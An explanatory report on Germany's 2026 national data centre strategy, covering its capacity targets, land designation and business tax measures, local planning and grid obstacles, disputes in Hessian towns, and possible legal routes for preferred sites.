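# Germany's 2026 data centre strategy: designating land and sending business tax to host municipalities

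## What did the German government propose and adopt in March 2026?

Germany's first data centre strategy (Rechenzentrumsstrategie) is a programme of 28 measures. The federal cabinet adopted it on 18 March 2026, on a proposal from Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs and state modernisation. It aims to at least double Germany's 2025 data centre capacity by 2030 and to at least quadruple its capacity for artificial intelligence. Most of the programme deals with electricity and technology, but two measures concern where data centres are built. The government wants to designate land as especially suitable for them, and it promised to look at ways to give the towns and villages that host them a larger share of the business tax.

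The strategy sets tasks for the ministries but is not a law, so any change to tax or planning law still needs an act of parliament. The digital ministry opened a consultation on it on 21 August 2025 to carry out the governing parties' coalition agreement, according to the German Datacenter Association's *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), an entry in parliament's lobby register. The consultation received more than 100 responses, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*, and the ministries then negotiated the text among themselves.

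### Who runs data centres, and who governs the land

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses servers, storage and network equipment, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Some operators offer colocation, meaning they provide the building, electricity, cooling and security, and rent space to customers who bring their own servers. Cloud companies sell computing, which customers use over the internet without owning the machines. The largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

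The colocation and cloud businesses overlap, because a cloud company can rent space from a colocation operator. The firm that runs a data centre in a given town may therefore not own the servers in it. Vantage Data Centers (VDC) builds and runs sites for cloud companies and puts its current investments in Germany at several billion. The strategy that the cabinet adopted, the Bundesregierung (federal government)'s *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), puts colocation at more than half of the German market and cloud use at 49 percent of capacity.

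Germany is a federation of 16 states, with roughly 11,000 municipalities below them. The federal parliament writes the general law on land-use planning and the business tax, and the states have a say in much of it through their own chamber, the Bundesrat. State authorities and municipalities mainly apply planning and permitting law, and each municipality draws up its own development plans, which are binding rules for how land may be used. The federal cabinet can set a national capacity target, but it cannot place a data centre in a particular village.

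### The targets and the starting point

The government counts capacity in megawatts of rated IT load, the maximum power that a data centre's infrastructure can supply to its servers, storage and network equipment. This is an imperfect measure of computing capacity, since a newer chip does more work with the same electricity. Members of parliament from the opposition party Die Linke asked about the measure in the summer. The government replied on 31 July that it had chosen it because it has become the international standard and allows the best comparison (Bundesregierung, *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität*, 2026).

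By that measure, Germany had 2,980 megawatts in 2025, the most of any country in Europe. This figure comes from a study by the Borderstep Institut for the digital industry association Bitkom. The United States has around 48,000 megawatts, according to Gleiss Lutz. About 2,000 German data centres have more than 100 kilowatts each, and the hundred largest, each above 5 megawatts, provide half of the total, according to Bitkom. The 2,000 centres and smaller installations together used about 21 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, some 4 percent of national consumption.

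How much of this capacity already serves AI is less certain. The Bundesregierung puts the share for AI and high-performance computing together at 15 percent, or "just under 500 megawatts". The slides of the underlying study, Bitkom (2025), give 530 megawatts, which would be nearer 18 percent. The consultancy Deloitte counts every data centre that could run AI and estimates 1,600 megawatts. Quadrupling that figure would give 6,400 megawatts, more than the doubled total for all data centres, so the targets of doubling total capacity and quadrupling AI capacity are compatible only on Borderstep's narrower count. The government chose that count because it considered it the most comprehensive and reliable.

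| | 2025 | Forecast for 2030 by Bitkom | Government target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 2,980 MW | 5,040 MW | at least 5,960 MW |
| Of which AI and high-performance computing | 530 MW | 2,020 MW | at least 2,120 MW |

The targets in the last column are simple multiples of the 2025 figures. The target of four times the AI capacity is close to the industry forecast that Bitkom published in November 2025, four months before the cabinet met. The target for total capacity is more ambitious. It exceeds the forecast by about 900 megawatts, nearly a third of all the capacity that existed in 2025. That extra capacity also needs land, grid connections and willing municipalities.

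More than a third of Germany's data centre capacity is in and around Frankfurt. The cluster grew there because of the city's banks and DE-CIX, a large internet exchange where networks pass traffic to one another. It is now running short of land and grid connections. The area around Berlin and the Rhenish lignite mining district west of Cologne are becoming more important as locations. Rural areas have a fifth of the country's data centres, but those that are very rural and economically weak have only 1.4 percent.

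Investment in German data centres reached a record 23.5 billion euros in 2026, 57 percent more than the year before, according to Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026). Hesse, Frankfurt's state, still ranks first, and Brandenburg is rising fastest. The federal government will find it hard to tell for a while whether this growth is enough to meet the target, because it has no complete list of data centres planned or under construction. It intends to report on the individual measures every year, but will first check progress towards the capacity targets at the end of the current legislative term.

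### Three fields of action

The 28 measures fall into three fields: ten on energy and sustainability, six on location and land, and twelve on technology and sovereignty.

The energy measures respond to a shortage of grid connections. Data centres compete for them with factories that are switching to electricity, with large heat pumps and above all with battery storage. The four transmission grid operators have requests to connect hundreds of gigawatts of storage. The government plans to propose new procedures for allocating connections. It also wants standard contracts that let a data centre connect before the grid can meet its full demand and draw more power as capacity grows. Other measures cover renewable electricity, waste heat and electricity prices.

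Under technology and sovereignty, the government wants Germany and Europe to depend less on American cloud companies and foreign hardware. It will support at least one "AI gigafactory", a very large and mainly commercial AI data centre under a European programme, and it is procuring a cloud platform for AI in public administration. Building more data centres in Germany will not bring independence by itself. Harald Wehnes, a computer scientist at the University of Würzburg who praised the strategy, pointed out in Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany vows to double data center capacity by 2030* that a Google or Amazon data centre in Frankfurt remains subject to US law.

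The measures on location and land include one on the business tax (Gewerbesteuer), a municipal tax on business profits. The tax office works out a base amount from a firm's taxable profit, and the municipality applies a percentage it chooses, called the municipal multiplier. If a firm has premises in several municipalities, they share the base amount, generally in proportion to the wages the firm pays in each. This division is called apportionment (Zerlegung).

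The six measures are these:

- Together with grid operators, states, municipalities and business development agencies, the government will develop a concept for designating preferred areas, in which brownfields such as former power stations, mines and factories could play a part.
- It will draw up criteria for assessing and ranking sites, and guidance for municipalities that want to attract data centres, building on existing work from Hesse and elsewhere.
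- It will support the expansion of fibre and mobile networks, because some applications need a data centre close to their users.
- It will examine a special apportionment rule for data centres.
- It will go through planning and permitting law with operators, in what it calls a "Praxis-Check", to find out where procedures could be faster and whether the law itself needs to change.
- It will collect examples of good practice in planning and permitting and discuss them regularly with states and municipalities.

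Apart from the work on telecommunications networks, all of this is preparation. The government promised to start every measure within twelve months and, where possible, to finish it in that time. Any extra federal spending depends on parliament approving the money. Gleiss Lutz welcomed the direction but left open whether and when the announcements would become law. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called the strategy an important signal but not a great leap (Bitkom, 2026).

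### "Will go" and "will examine"

The international press described the plan in firmer terms. On 17 March, the day before the cabinet met, Rinke and Burger (2026) reported for Reuters that business taxes "will go to the town or city that attracts the new center", and no longer to the place where the company has its headquarters. CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television, attributed much the same plan to Wildberger, with the tax due where the data centre stands rather than where the operating company is registered.

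The cabinet adopted a much weaker tax measure, which commits the government only to examining the change. Both the measure's heading and the sentence containing the commitment end in the verb *prüfen*, to examine. The government's stated aim is to give host municipalities a larger and more even share of the revenue, not all of it. The wording also covers only the "exclusive" operation of data centres, so a company that runs one alongside another business might fall outside the rule. The press reports also misdescribe the current system. The municipality where a company has its headquarters has no special claim to the tax, but it tends to collect most of the money because most of the payroll is there.

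Wildberger seems to have been more careful than the reports suggest. *Data centers*, an article on the German technology site heise online that also appeared before the cabinet meeting, quotes him directly as saying the goal was that the tax "is partly levied where the data center is located". A possible model was the existing split for wind turbines and large solar installations, in which one part goes to the municipality with the installation and another to the municipality where the operator is based. The digital ministry planned to settle the details in the following weeks with the finance ministry, which has the main responsibility for tax. CGTN and heise online carry the same remark by Wildberger about Germany's need to catch up internationally, so they probably drew on the same briefing. If so, "partly" was left out of the paraphrase, and the direct quotation is the better evidence.

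The idea dates back to at least December 2024, when parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, completed a paper titled *Gewerbesteuerliche Anreize für Gemeinden zur Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren* ("business tax incentives for municipalities to attract data centres").

On land, too, the strategy commits the government to less than the announcement suggested. Reuters listed "dedicating land for development" among Wildberger's proposals. The ministry's press release, which the industry network Silicon Saxony reproduces in machine translation in *BMDS* (2026), includes "rapid designation and development of suitable areas". In the strategy, the government says only that it could make sense to designate especially suitable areas and then possibly market them, provided that certain preferential rules apply there in return. It names no sites and does not spell out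 the rules. In *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, a letter to the coalition's members of parliament on the day of the cabinet decision, Wildberger (2026) added that politicians would propose land but private companies would decide where to build. He mentions making land attractive to investors and municipalities but does not mention the business tax.

The tax came up again a month later in a speech to the Bundestag on 16 April, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Wildberger, 2026). Wildberger said the government was raising local acceptance by "wanting" to let municipalities with new data centres share in the revenue. This went further than examining the idea but was not a commitment, and he gave no percentage or date. He was more definite about capacity, which he put at over six gigawatts by 2030.

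At least for the tax, the examination led to a new apportionment rule. The cabinet had approved it by 2 September, as Bitkom (2026) noted that day, and it is now a clause in the draft Income Tax Reform Act 2027. On 2 December, the larger share for municipalities was still a promise, which the Christian Democrat politician Thomas Jarzombek repeated in connection with an AI conference in Potsdam, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026).

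## Why do data centre projects stall at the local level?

Large data centre projects in Germany mostly stall either because the site cannot get enough electricity for years or because the local council is unwilling to zone the land. A grid operator allocates the connection, the council adopts the development plan, and building and environmental authorities issue the permits. The council has by far the most freedom, because it can reject a project that breaks no rules, while the authorities must grant a permit if the project meets the legal requirements.

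| Step | Main legal basis | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Energy Industry Act (EnWG) | The distribution or transmission grid operator | Often years; in one case near Frankfurt until 2037 |
| Land-use plan, a zoning outline for the whole municipality | Federal Building Code (BauGB) | The council, or a regional association around Frankfurt; a higher authority approves it | Usually changed alongside the development plan |
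| Development plan | Federal Building Code and land-use ordinance (BauNVO) | The council | No legal deadline; often two years or more for a large site |
| Building permit | The state's building code | The building authority of the county or city | Usually months |
| Emissions permit for emergency generators | Federal Immission Control Act (BImSchG) | A state environmental authority | Seven months by law once the application is complete; one and two years in two Frankfurt cases |

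### A site with enough electricity

A developer first looks for land near strong power lines and fibre. Operators also often cite internet exchanges and an existing cluster of digital businesses, according to Libbe (2026), a researcher at the German Institute of Urban Affairs (Difu). Libbe expects growth to continue mainly where data centres already stand, because existing data and services attract more of both. So demand for new sites is strongest where land and grid capacity are already short.

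The projects have also become much larger. Until recently, operators mostly built data centres with less than 5 megawatts of connection capacity. In *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check*, a ranking for the environmental group Greenpeace, Kuhn and Vargas (2026) found 33 projects above 100 megawatts planned or under construction at the end of October 2026. They estimate that one site of that size can use as much electricity as 300,000 households.

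The developer asks the grid operator for a connection. Grid operators have handled these requests first come, first served, a principle the government wants to replace. Grids are at capacity and requests can take years, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Germany’s national Data Centre Strategy*. *Positionen der GDA für eine nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, the German Datacenter Association's answer to the ministry's consultation, puts competing requests from battery storage at 204 gigawatts, compared with about 1.6 gigawatts of battery storage in operation.

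A Federal Court of Justice ruling in November 2024 had made the queue worse by applying a 2007 regulation on connecting power stations to large batteries. According to the association, this gave battery developers priority without any test of whether their projects were likely to be built. It warned that, without a change, the requests would block the transmission operators' connection points into the 2030s. It wanted capacity to go to the projects that are ready first. Developers would need secured land, a credible timetable and enough money, so those without a site could not reserve electricity either.

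In Maintal, east of Frankfurt, the grid problem led to a local dispute. The American operator EdgeConneX planned to run its data centre on its own gas-fired power station until it could connect to the grid, perhaps in 2037. According to Kuhn and Vargas, the company has put the project on hold because of protests by a citizens' initiative. But the wait of more than ten years for a grid connection also gave the company reason to hesitate, and Greenpeace campaigns against new gas plants.

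### What the land is zoned for

If a development plan already allows a data centre on the site, the developer can apply for permits straight away. Authorities usually treat a data centre as a business that does not disturb its neighbours significantly. It can therefore be built in commercial and industrial zones, in town centres and even in zones that mix housing with business, as Kreisl explained in a talk for the Schader-Stiftung, a foundation in Darmstadt. A council can also create a special zone for data centres. For a campus of several large halls, only commercial, industrial and special zones are realistic.

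Emergency generators can further limit where a data centre can be built. They need an emissions permit if their maximum combined heat input from fuel exceeds 50 megawatts. According to Kreisl, needing this permit may indicate that the data centre is a serious nuisance and belongs in an industrial zone. Diesel generators turn roughly two fifths of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so the threshold corresponds to about 20 megawatts of backup power. A data centre above 100 megawatts that backs up its full load with diesel far exceeds that.

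Councils can exclude data centres even from zones that would otherwise allow them. Section 1(9) of the federal land-use ordinance, the *Verordnung über die bauliche Nutzung der Grundstücke (BauNVO)*, lets councils rule out particular kinds of building in a development plan if special planning reasons justify it.

Many sites have no development plan. On these sites, a new building in a built-up area must fit in with its surroundings. The Federal Building Code is much stricter outside built-up areas, where it keeps the countryside largely free of buildings and favours only certain uses, such as farms and wind turbines. A large data centre does not normally qualify, so although a field beside a substation may be the best site for electricity, the developer usually cannot build there until the council adopts a plan.

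Even a council that wants data centres is not entirely free to zone land for them, because its plans must be compatible with regional planning goals. Hattersheim, a town west of Frankfurt, wanted a special zone for data centres and had to apply in November 2022 for permission to depart from the regional plan for southern Hesse. The Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt, the state authority for southern Hesse, set out its assessment in the 44-page *Zielabweichungsverfahren der Stadt Hattersheim am Main*. In nearby Raunheim, the council voted unanimously in June 2022 for a heating concept that included data centres as a source of heat. The town's administration pointed out in its *Stellungnahme der Verwaltung* that the council sets the aims, but they must fit the higher-level plans.

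### How a council makes a plan

The council first resolves to draw up a plan. The town consults residents and other authorities on a preliminary draft, revises it, and then publishes the full draft with an environmental report for about a month. Anyone may object. The council must weigh the objections against the reasons for the project before it adopts the plan as a local by-law. If the draft changes substantially, the town has to consult again. Parliament tried to speed this up in 2023 by making online consultation the rule and streamlining repeat consultations, according to Brandenburg's guidance on the reform, *MEE Digitalisierungsnovelle*.

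Alongside the plan, the town usually negotiates a contract with the developer. It can cover construction traffic routes, building design, noise protection and the supply of waste heat. This is the council's best opportunity to get something in return, because the developer still needs its vote.

In Nierstein, a wine town on the Rhine, the council adopted a plan for a large data centre on the site of a former American barracks. According to Stadt Nierstein's *Bebauungsplan „Rhein-Selz-Park, II / Rechenzentrum“* (2026), the US forces left in 2009, the federal government sold the land to a private investor in 2014, and the town issued its closing statement on the data centre plan on 15 January 2026. Although the council had agreed and the land was a brownfield, the preparatory work ten months later, in November, still consisted of relocating lizards and putting up nesting boxes, as described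 in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nistkästen und Schuttzäune* (2026).

### Why ministers cannot overrule a council

Article 28 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees municipalities the right to regulate local affairs themselves, within the limits of the law. The Federal Building Code applies this principle to land use and gives nobody a legal right to a development plan, so even a developer who has bought land, secured electricity and found customers cannot sue the town for one.

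State authorities supervise the municipalities, but in planning matters they check only whether a decision is lawful. They cannot replace a lawful decision with one they consider better for the economy. The federal government has no authority over a council. It could only ask parliament to change planning law, within the limits of Article 28.

Once a council has resolved to draw up a plan, it can also block unwanted building with a development freeze (Veränderungssperre), which normally lasts two years and can be extended. Groß-Gerau, a county town south-west of Frankfurt, imposed one in April 2023 for its Lausböhl-Weidäcker area. Its planning office later found an error in the publication that the town could not correct, and in June 2024 it recommended adopting the freeze again, according to Stadt Groß-Gerau's *Bebauungsplan Lausböhl-Weidäcker* (2024). In 2025 the town was considering a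 data centre in the Lausböhl business park.

A council has less discretion once it has adopted a plan that allows data centres. A change in local opinion is then not a valid reason to refuse a building permit that complies with the plan. Opponents therefore have good reason to act before the plan is adopted, and most of the documented disputes are about zoning.

### The building permit and the generators

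Before granting a building permit, the authority checks whether the project complies with the development plan, the state's building rules (including fire safety), emissions law and other rules such as water law. A developer who converts an existing building must meet the same requirements, according to the law firm GÖRG's *Genehmigungsrechtliche Herausforderungen an die Umnutzung von Bestandsimmobilien zu Data Centern* (2026).

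The emissions permit often takes longer. It covers the rows of diesel generators that a data centre keeps for power cuts, which produce exhaust gases and noise even though they normally run only for tests. In Frankfurt, the Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt decides on these permits. Its *Genehmigungsbescheid* (2025) for a data centre of the American operator Equinix in the Griesheim district records an application that arrived on 2 April 2024 and a permit dated 27 March 2025, just under a year later. A second *Genehmigungsbescheid* (2025) from the same authority, for a data centre in the Schwanheim district, shows that the process took two years, from 7 September 2023 to 10 September 2025.

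The German Datacenter Association complains that these procedures often last more than a year. The dates of the two permits are consistent with that, though two permits are not a representative sample. The association blames rules written for plants that run continuously, which authorities interpret in different ways when they set chimney heights or permitted operating hours. The seven-month legal deadline offers limited protection because it starts only when the application is complete.

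### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented refusal is in Groß-Gerau, where Vantage Data Centers wanted to invest 2.5 billion euros in five buildings with 174 megawatts on 14 hectares. On 3 February 2026 the council rejected the project by 18 votes to 14, according to Brussels Signal's *German town turns down €2.5 billion data centre project by US investor* (2026). BeBeez's *Vantage denied permission for data center outside Frankfurt* (2026) reports that the vote was only on whether to start contract negotiations, so the council never had to decide on a plan for the data centre.

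To inform the decision, the town's planning office assessed the project in *Ansiedlung Rechenzentrum* (Stadt Groß-Gerau, 2025). It rated strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks in 14 fields, each on a scale up to five. For the local climate, it gave the project zero for strengths and four for weaknesses, because the large buildings would hinder cooling at night and obstruct the flow of cold air. It gave the same scores for critical infrastructure, partly because a data centre could become a target for terrorism or sabotage. It also expected few permanent jobs compared with other businesses on the same area of land.

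Waste heat scored five points for opportunities, the highest mark in the assessment, but also four for weaknesses. The town would need an expensive heat network with pipes around 60 centimetres wide, and it could not require residents to connect. The office also saw advantages in cleaning up contaminated ground and restoring a stream on the site. It did not recommend refusing the project, but considered it viable only under strict conditions, with binding contracts in place before planning began. The council then declined to negotiate those contracts.

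Opponents argued that the buildings would dominate the townscape. The Greens warned that the data centre would block a fresh-air corridor and heat its surroundings like 93,000 ovens or 23,000 saunas. The arithmetic is sound, since 174 megawatts divided among 23,000 saunas is about 7.6 kilowatts each, a plausible figure for a sauna heater. But the comparison assumes that the data centre always runs at full power, and it does not subtract any heat that a heating network could use.

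The council also disagreed about tax revenue. Susanne Theisen-Canibol, who leads the Social Democrats' group, objected that the money would not stay in the town, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *Vantage Refused Approval For Data Center Project Outside Frankfurt*. Thomas Hlubek, the Christian Democrats' leader, called the decision disastrous because the town was giving up millions in tax revenue. The planning office's view was closer to the sceptics'. It forecast low to moderate business tax revenue, which would reach the predicted level after about ten years at the earliest.

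The site in Groß-Gerau was a brownfield, already completely sealed by earlier use. This case weakens the hope that building on brownfields avoids local conflict. Reusing the land addressed some environmental objections, but not those about the new buildings' height or heat.

In July 2026, Stack Infrastructure cancelled another large project in Hesse, a 3 billion euro data centre near Babenhausen, south-east of Frankfurt, with up to 200 permanent jobs. The reason was uncertainty over support from local government, according to *Stack Infrastructure Cancels Planned Data Center in Hesse, Germany* (Oladimeji, 2026). The owner of the site, the car parts supplier Aumovio, blamed "protracted and uncertain processes". This is the landowner's account, but it shows that a town can lose a project without formally rejecting it.

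In Bad Vilbel, north of Frankfurt, Vantage faces opposition to a campus with 160 megawatts of IT capacity on about ten hectares beside a new housing area. On 4 February 2025 the company presented the town's planning committee with a preliminary draft amendment to the local plan (Vantage Data Centers, *5. Änderung Bebauungsplan „Im Schleid“*, 2025). Opponents wrote in a petition, *Stellungnahme zur Petition*, that the project was about three times the usual size and almost unique in Germany. Kuhn and Vargas list 33 projects above 100 megawatts, so it is no longer so unusual, but few towns would welcome one next to homes and playgrounds. Kuhn and Vargas still counted Bad Vilbel as a live project in autumn 2026.

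The conflict is spreading beyond the Frankfurt region. In November 2026, residents of Wenzenbach, near Regensburg in Bavaria, protested against a Spanish investor's plan to build what would be Germany's largest data centre. They fear noise, heat, high water consumption and damage to nature, according to idowa's *Wenzenbacher protestieren mit Traktor und Pferden gegen XXL-Rechenzentrum* (2026).

In Brandenburg the main criticism concerns water. Amazon plans data centres in Baruth/Mark and Massen, where water is already scarce. Kuhn and Vargas call both projects unacceptable and accuse the company of presenting no comprehensible water strategy. But the two projects they rate best, in Lübbenau and Nauen, are also in Brandenburg. They attribute the good scores to closed cooling circuits, on-site storage and renewable electricity from the region. A data centre's design therefore makes a considerable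 difference, even to a critical campaign group.

Some councils approve data centres. In August 2026 the way was cleared for the first one in Gießen, a university city north of Frankfurt, along with a new business park, according to ntv's *Erstes Rechenzentrum Gießens darf gebaut werden* (2026). The developer had not yet chosen an operator. The project may heat nearby homes, although critics doubt there is enough demand for the heat, according to Baxtel's *Frankfurt Suburb Council Approves Data Center Proposal*. Nobody can reliably say what share of projects councils refuse, because the federal government has no complete list of planned data centres. Greenpeace's list is also incomplete, since it no longer includes Groß-Gerau and Babenhausen.

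### The main bottleneck

The German Datacenter Association, which represents around 260 companies, says the availability of power is the industry's main worry and the shortage of connection points strongly influences the choice of site. It sees slow and inconsistent permitting as another central obstacle. The association accepts that grid operators will not be able to meet every request in the medium term, and it is arguing about who should be served first.

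The *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2025) from VKU, the municipal utilities' association, lists a lack of suitable land, missing power and fibre connections, and long permitting procedures without clearly ranking them. In the association's view, these obstacles slow investment outside the established clusters. Sending data centres elsewhere to relieve Frankfurt may be difficult, because other regions have their own bottlenecks and customers still prefer the clusters. VKU wants permits within twelve months and warns that noise, emissions and the demand for land and water can provoke resistance.

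Both associations have an interest in the outcome. Operators would rather discuss grids and authorities than neighbours' objections to their buildings, and municipal utilities want to invest in data centres themselves and sell the waste heat. But other sources support the operators' complaint about electricity. Ashurst also describes grids as full, and the 2037 date for Maintal comes from a campaign group with no interest in helping the industry.

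They disagree most sharply with urban researchers over local planning. The law firm Latham & Watkins told the ministry that some municipalities use plans to prevent data centres. It cited Frankfurt's development plan M44, which marks priority areas for data centres but, according to the firm, makes new buildings and extensions practically impossible. The firm wants a higher-level rule to stop local planning from blocking strategically important projects.

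Libbe sees Frankfurt as an interesting example for other cities. The city is replacing case-by-case decisions with a concept meant to define suitable and excluded areas, along with guidelines on design and links to heat planning. Libbe argues that a finished data centre mainly affects its local area, so public acceptance depends on local control, which should not be treated as an obstacle.

The Groß-Gerau case gives Libbe's argument some support. The planning office's doubts concerned cold air, heat pipes and the scale of the buildings, which a town can assess better than a federal ministry. Overriding the council would have removed its veto without resolving any of these doubts. But Latham & Watkins also has a point. A map of suitable areas creates no capacity if the rules for those areas leave no room to build, and Libbe does not show that Frankfurt's approach has made residents more willing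 to accept data centres.

A municipality decides whether to draw up a plan, which uses to allow and what to demand in a contract. It also influences the pace, since its staff prepare the documents and its council sets the dates. It can make a site more attractive by planning a heat network early. Its influence over regional plans and state permits is limited, because it can apply, comment and supply documents, but others decide. It has practically no control over the capacity of the high-voltage grid, even if it owns the local utility.

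Grid capacity is therefore the main obstacle, because a shortage stops projects even in towns that want them. A council's refusal comes second, since it can end a project at one site but leaves the developer free to try another municipality. Permits come third. They delay projects by a year or two, but none of the failed projects in Hesse described here collapsed over a building or emissions permit. The obstacles also reinforce each other, because a developer turned away by one town needs another site with free grid capacity, and such sites are rare around Frankfurt.

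## How would designating land for data centres work?

Designating land achieves little by itself under German law. A federal list of preferred areas would show investors where to look, but on most sites nobody could build until the municipal council adopted a development plan, unless the land already had a suitable plan or the Federal Building Code were changed. In mid-July 2026 the government had not yet developed its promised concept, according to Hog and Frieser (2026) of the law firm GÖRG in *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*. The measure's value depends on the legal form the government chooses and the advantages it gives preferred areas.

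### Preferred areas and brownfields

The German federal government wants authorities to identify land early, secure it through planning and connect it to infrastructure. It expects this to help investors decide faster and to keep data centres away from unsuitable places. It concedes that such planning is often missing today, so clusters of data centres grow without enough coordination with the power grid, waste heat use or water supply.

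The concept for preferred areas mainly covers the first of these tasks, identifying the land. The government has yet to define the preferential rules, which could include reserved grid capacity, faster permits or a financial advantage, each of which would need a different authority or law. Without any of them, designating a preferred area would do little more than advertise the land. Bitkom complained on the day of the cabinet decision that the strategy was too often vague, and the land measure is a good example.

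Grid operators are supposed to help draw up the concept, which is its most promising part. The government wants to give transmission operators more freedom to hold capacity for data centres. It also accepts that local grid operators need a coordinated policy on sites to steer capacity effectively. The municipal utilities' association made a similar proposal in the 2025 consultation, asking for priority zones near substations and heat networks (VKU, 2025).

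A town that zones land early might also improve a developer's chance of getting a grid connection. The transmission operators planned to switch in April 2026 from first come, first served to ranking projects by how far they have progressed, according to the law firm Luther's *The Federal Government's Data Centre Strategy* (2026). A project on a plot with clear ownership and an adopted development plan should look more advanced than one on a field where the developer holds only an option.

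Within the preferred areas, the government gives priority to ready-to-use brownfields where no other user is likely to compete for the grid connection. Brownfields usually already have at least some roads, pipes and cables, and building on them saves open land. Former power stations are especially attractive because high-voltage lines run to them.

Planning law already favours brownfields somewhat, because municipalities have to justify converting farmland or forest to other uses. The Bundesrat wants to extend this duty to peat soils, according to its opinion on the current Building Code reform, which the Bundesregierung (2026) passed on to parliament in August.

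The government does not estimate how many brownfields would meet all its conditions. The number may be small, at least for the largest projects. A disused factory in a town may have a good connection but too little space for a campus like those proposed in Bad Vilbel (10 hectares) and Groß-Gerau (14 hectares). A former mine may have the space but be too far away for customers who want to be near Frankfurt.

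### Criteria and guidance for municipalities

The criteria list and the guidance are meant for towns that have never dealt with a data centre developer. The government first wants to evaluate existing local policies with the states and municipalities. It stresses that they have the main responsibility, so councils will be free to ignore the criteria and guidance.

WFBB, Brandenburg's economic development agency, has already published some of this advice in a guide for the state's municipalities, drawing on experience from local government and business. WFBB urges municipalities that want data centres to develop and prepare available land themselves rather than wait for a developer to propose a site.

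Ranking sites is hard because the criteria conflict. The government points out that places with enough grid capacity sometimes lack a suitable heat network. According to Hog and Frieser, the June 2026 bill to amend the Energy Efficiency Act deals with this problem through exemptions. New data centres would have to reuse at least 10 percent of their energy, rising to 15 percent from 2027 and 20 percent from 2028, but they could be exempt if, for instance, there is no suitable heat network nearby.

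If the list gives most weight to electricity, data centres could therefore be built where they do not have to supply any heat. Giving most weight to heat would favour sites close to homes, where neighbours are more likely to object and the grid may be full. The government has not said which should count for more. It also wants to support both the established clusters and sites elsewhere, which makes a national ranking even harder.

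The list could still help small towns. Groß-Gerau's planning office could assess its project in detail, but a village with one or two planners may not know which questions to ask until the developer has presented a design. Standard questions about water, generators, building heights and heat would strengthen the village's position in negotiations, even if the answers led it to refuse the project.

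### The practice check and the exchange of good practice

The two permitting measures also apply to data centres outside preferred areas. In the "practice check" with operators, the federal government will look at planning law, building permits and the emissions permits for emergency generators, with particular attention to digitising the procedures.

Under existing rules, the states could agree on common requirements for generators' chimney heights and running hours without waiting for parliament. An operator with sites in several states could then reuse much of its application, and the authorities would have fewer points to clarify.

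Hog and Frieser point out that the check does not change any law by itself. They also doubt that authorities can much shorten emissions procedures or the examination of nature and species protection on large sites. Luther thinks environmental requirements are often the main cause of delay, because authorities have to consider soil, water, wildlife and noise and usually need expert reports on them. The firm would prefer simpler requirements to faster procedures. This would save more time, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's promise to maintain environmental standards.

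The regular exchange of good practice with states and municipalities costs little and could help authorities that see a data centre application once in ten years. Luther also recommends more staff for authorities and municipalities, which the strategy does not provide. Guidelines are of limited use to an office without enough staff to review applications. Ashurst notes that the permitting measures are limited to reviewing current practice and producing guidelines.

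### Four legal routes to a preferred area

The government has not said what legal status a preferred area would have. Four routes are plausible, and they differ most in how much freedom they leave the council.

| Route | Who must act | Does it bind the municipality? | What it would shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority area in a state or regional plan | The state or a regional planning body | Yes, the municipality may not plan against it, but normally decides when to adopt a development plan | Disputes with higher-level plans |
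| Special zone in a development plan | The council | The council binds itself | The developer no longer has to wait for a plan |
| Privilege outside built-up areas | The federal parliament | Yes, the municipality could object only on legal grounds | The project no longer needs a development plan |
| Register of suitable sites | The federal government, a state or a development agency | No | The search for land |

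A priority area in a regional plan keeps land free for a particular use. The municipal council could no longer zone that land for housing or a logistics park. It would still have to adopt a development plan before anyone could build a data centre there, and a state can order a municipality to adopt one only in exceptional cases. The main benefit is that local and regional plans agree from the start. Hattersheim, for example, might not have had to apply to depart from the regional plan. But regional plans take years to revise, so this route is better suited to data centres built in the 2030s than to meeting the 2030 target.

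A special zone gives the developer much more certainty, because the town can no longer refuse a project that complies with the plan. A council can adopt such a plan before it knows who will operate the data centre, much as happened in Gießen.

A council that zones private land before negotiating a contract gives up much of its influence over the project. It can keep some influence by buying the land before zoning it and setting conditions when it sells, but small towns may not have the money.

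The third route, a privilege in section 35 of the Federal Building Code, would take the zoning decision away from the council. The section lists projects that developers may build outside built-up areas without a development plan, as long as the site has the necessary access and no public interests stand in the way. A permit would still need the municipality's consent, but the municipality could refuse only for legal reasons. If it refused unlawfully, the state could override it.

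eco, the internet industry's association, wants parliament to add data centres to the list. It argues that they serve society as a whole, like other infrastructure in section 35, and often depend on a particular location because they need large plots close to strong power lines. Such plots are rarely available in built-up areas, or only with considerable conflict. In its April comments on the draft reform of the Building Code, Bitkom (2026) asked for a limited privilege along with clear deadlines and faster plans for individual projects. Industry proposals would tie the privilege closely to existing power, telecommunications and heat networks.

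Large batteries already have a privilege of this kind. Developers are planning them beside solar and wind farms and as separate installations, in what Thiessen (2026) calls a "run" on battery storage. The privilege applies only within 200 metres of substations and power stations, and VKU (2026) wants this extended to at least 500 metres.

The same limit would be tight for a data centre. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers less than 13 hectares, and the substation itself takes up some of that. The project in Groß-Gerau needed 14 hectares. Measuring from the substation's fence instead of its centre would leave more room, and a radius of 500 metres would give 79 hectares. Under such a rule, batteries and data centres would compete for the same fields as well as the same grid connections.

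A general privilege would also undermine the priority for brownfields. A developer who may build on a field beside a substation has little reason to clean up a former factory. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the privilege to preferred areas, which would give the designation legal effect. A stronger precedent is the 2022 law that required the states to set aside about 2 percent of Germany's land for wind turbines by the end of 2032. The data centre strategy contains no comparable quota.

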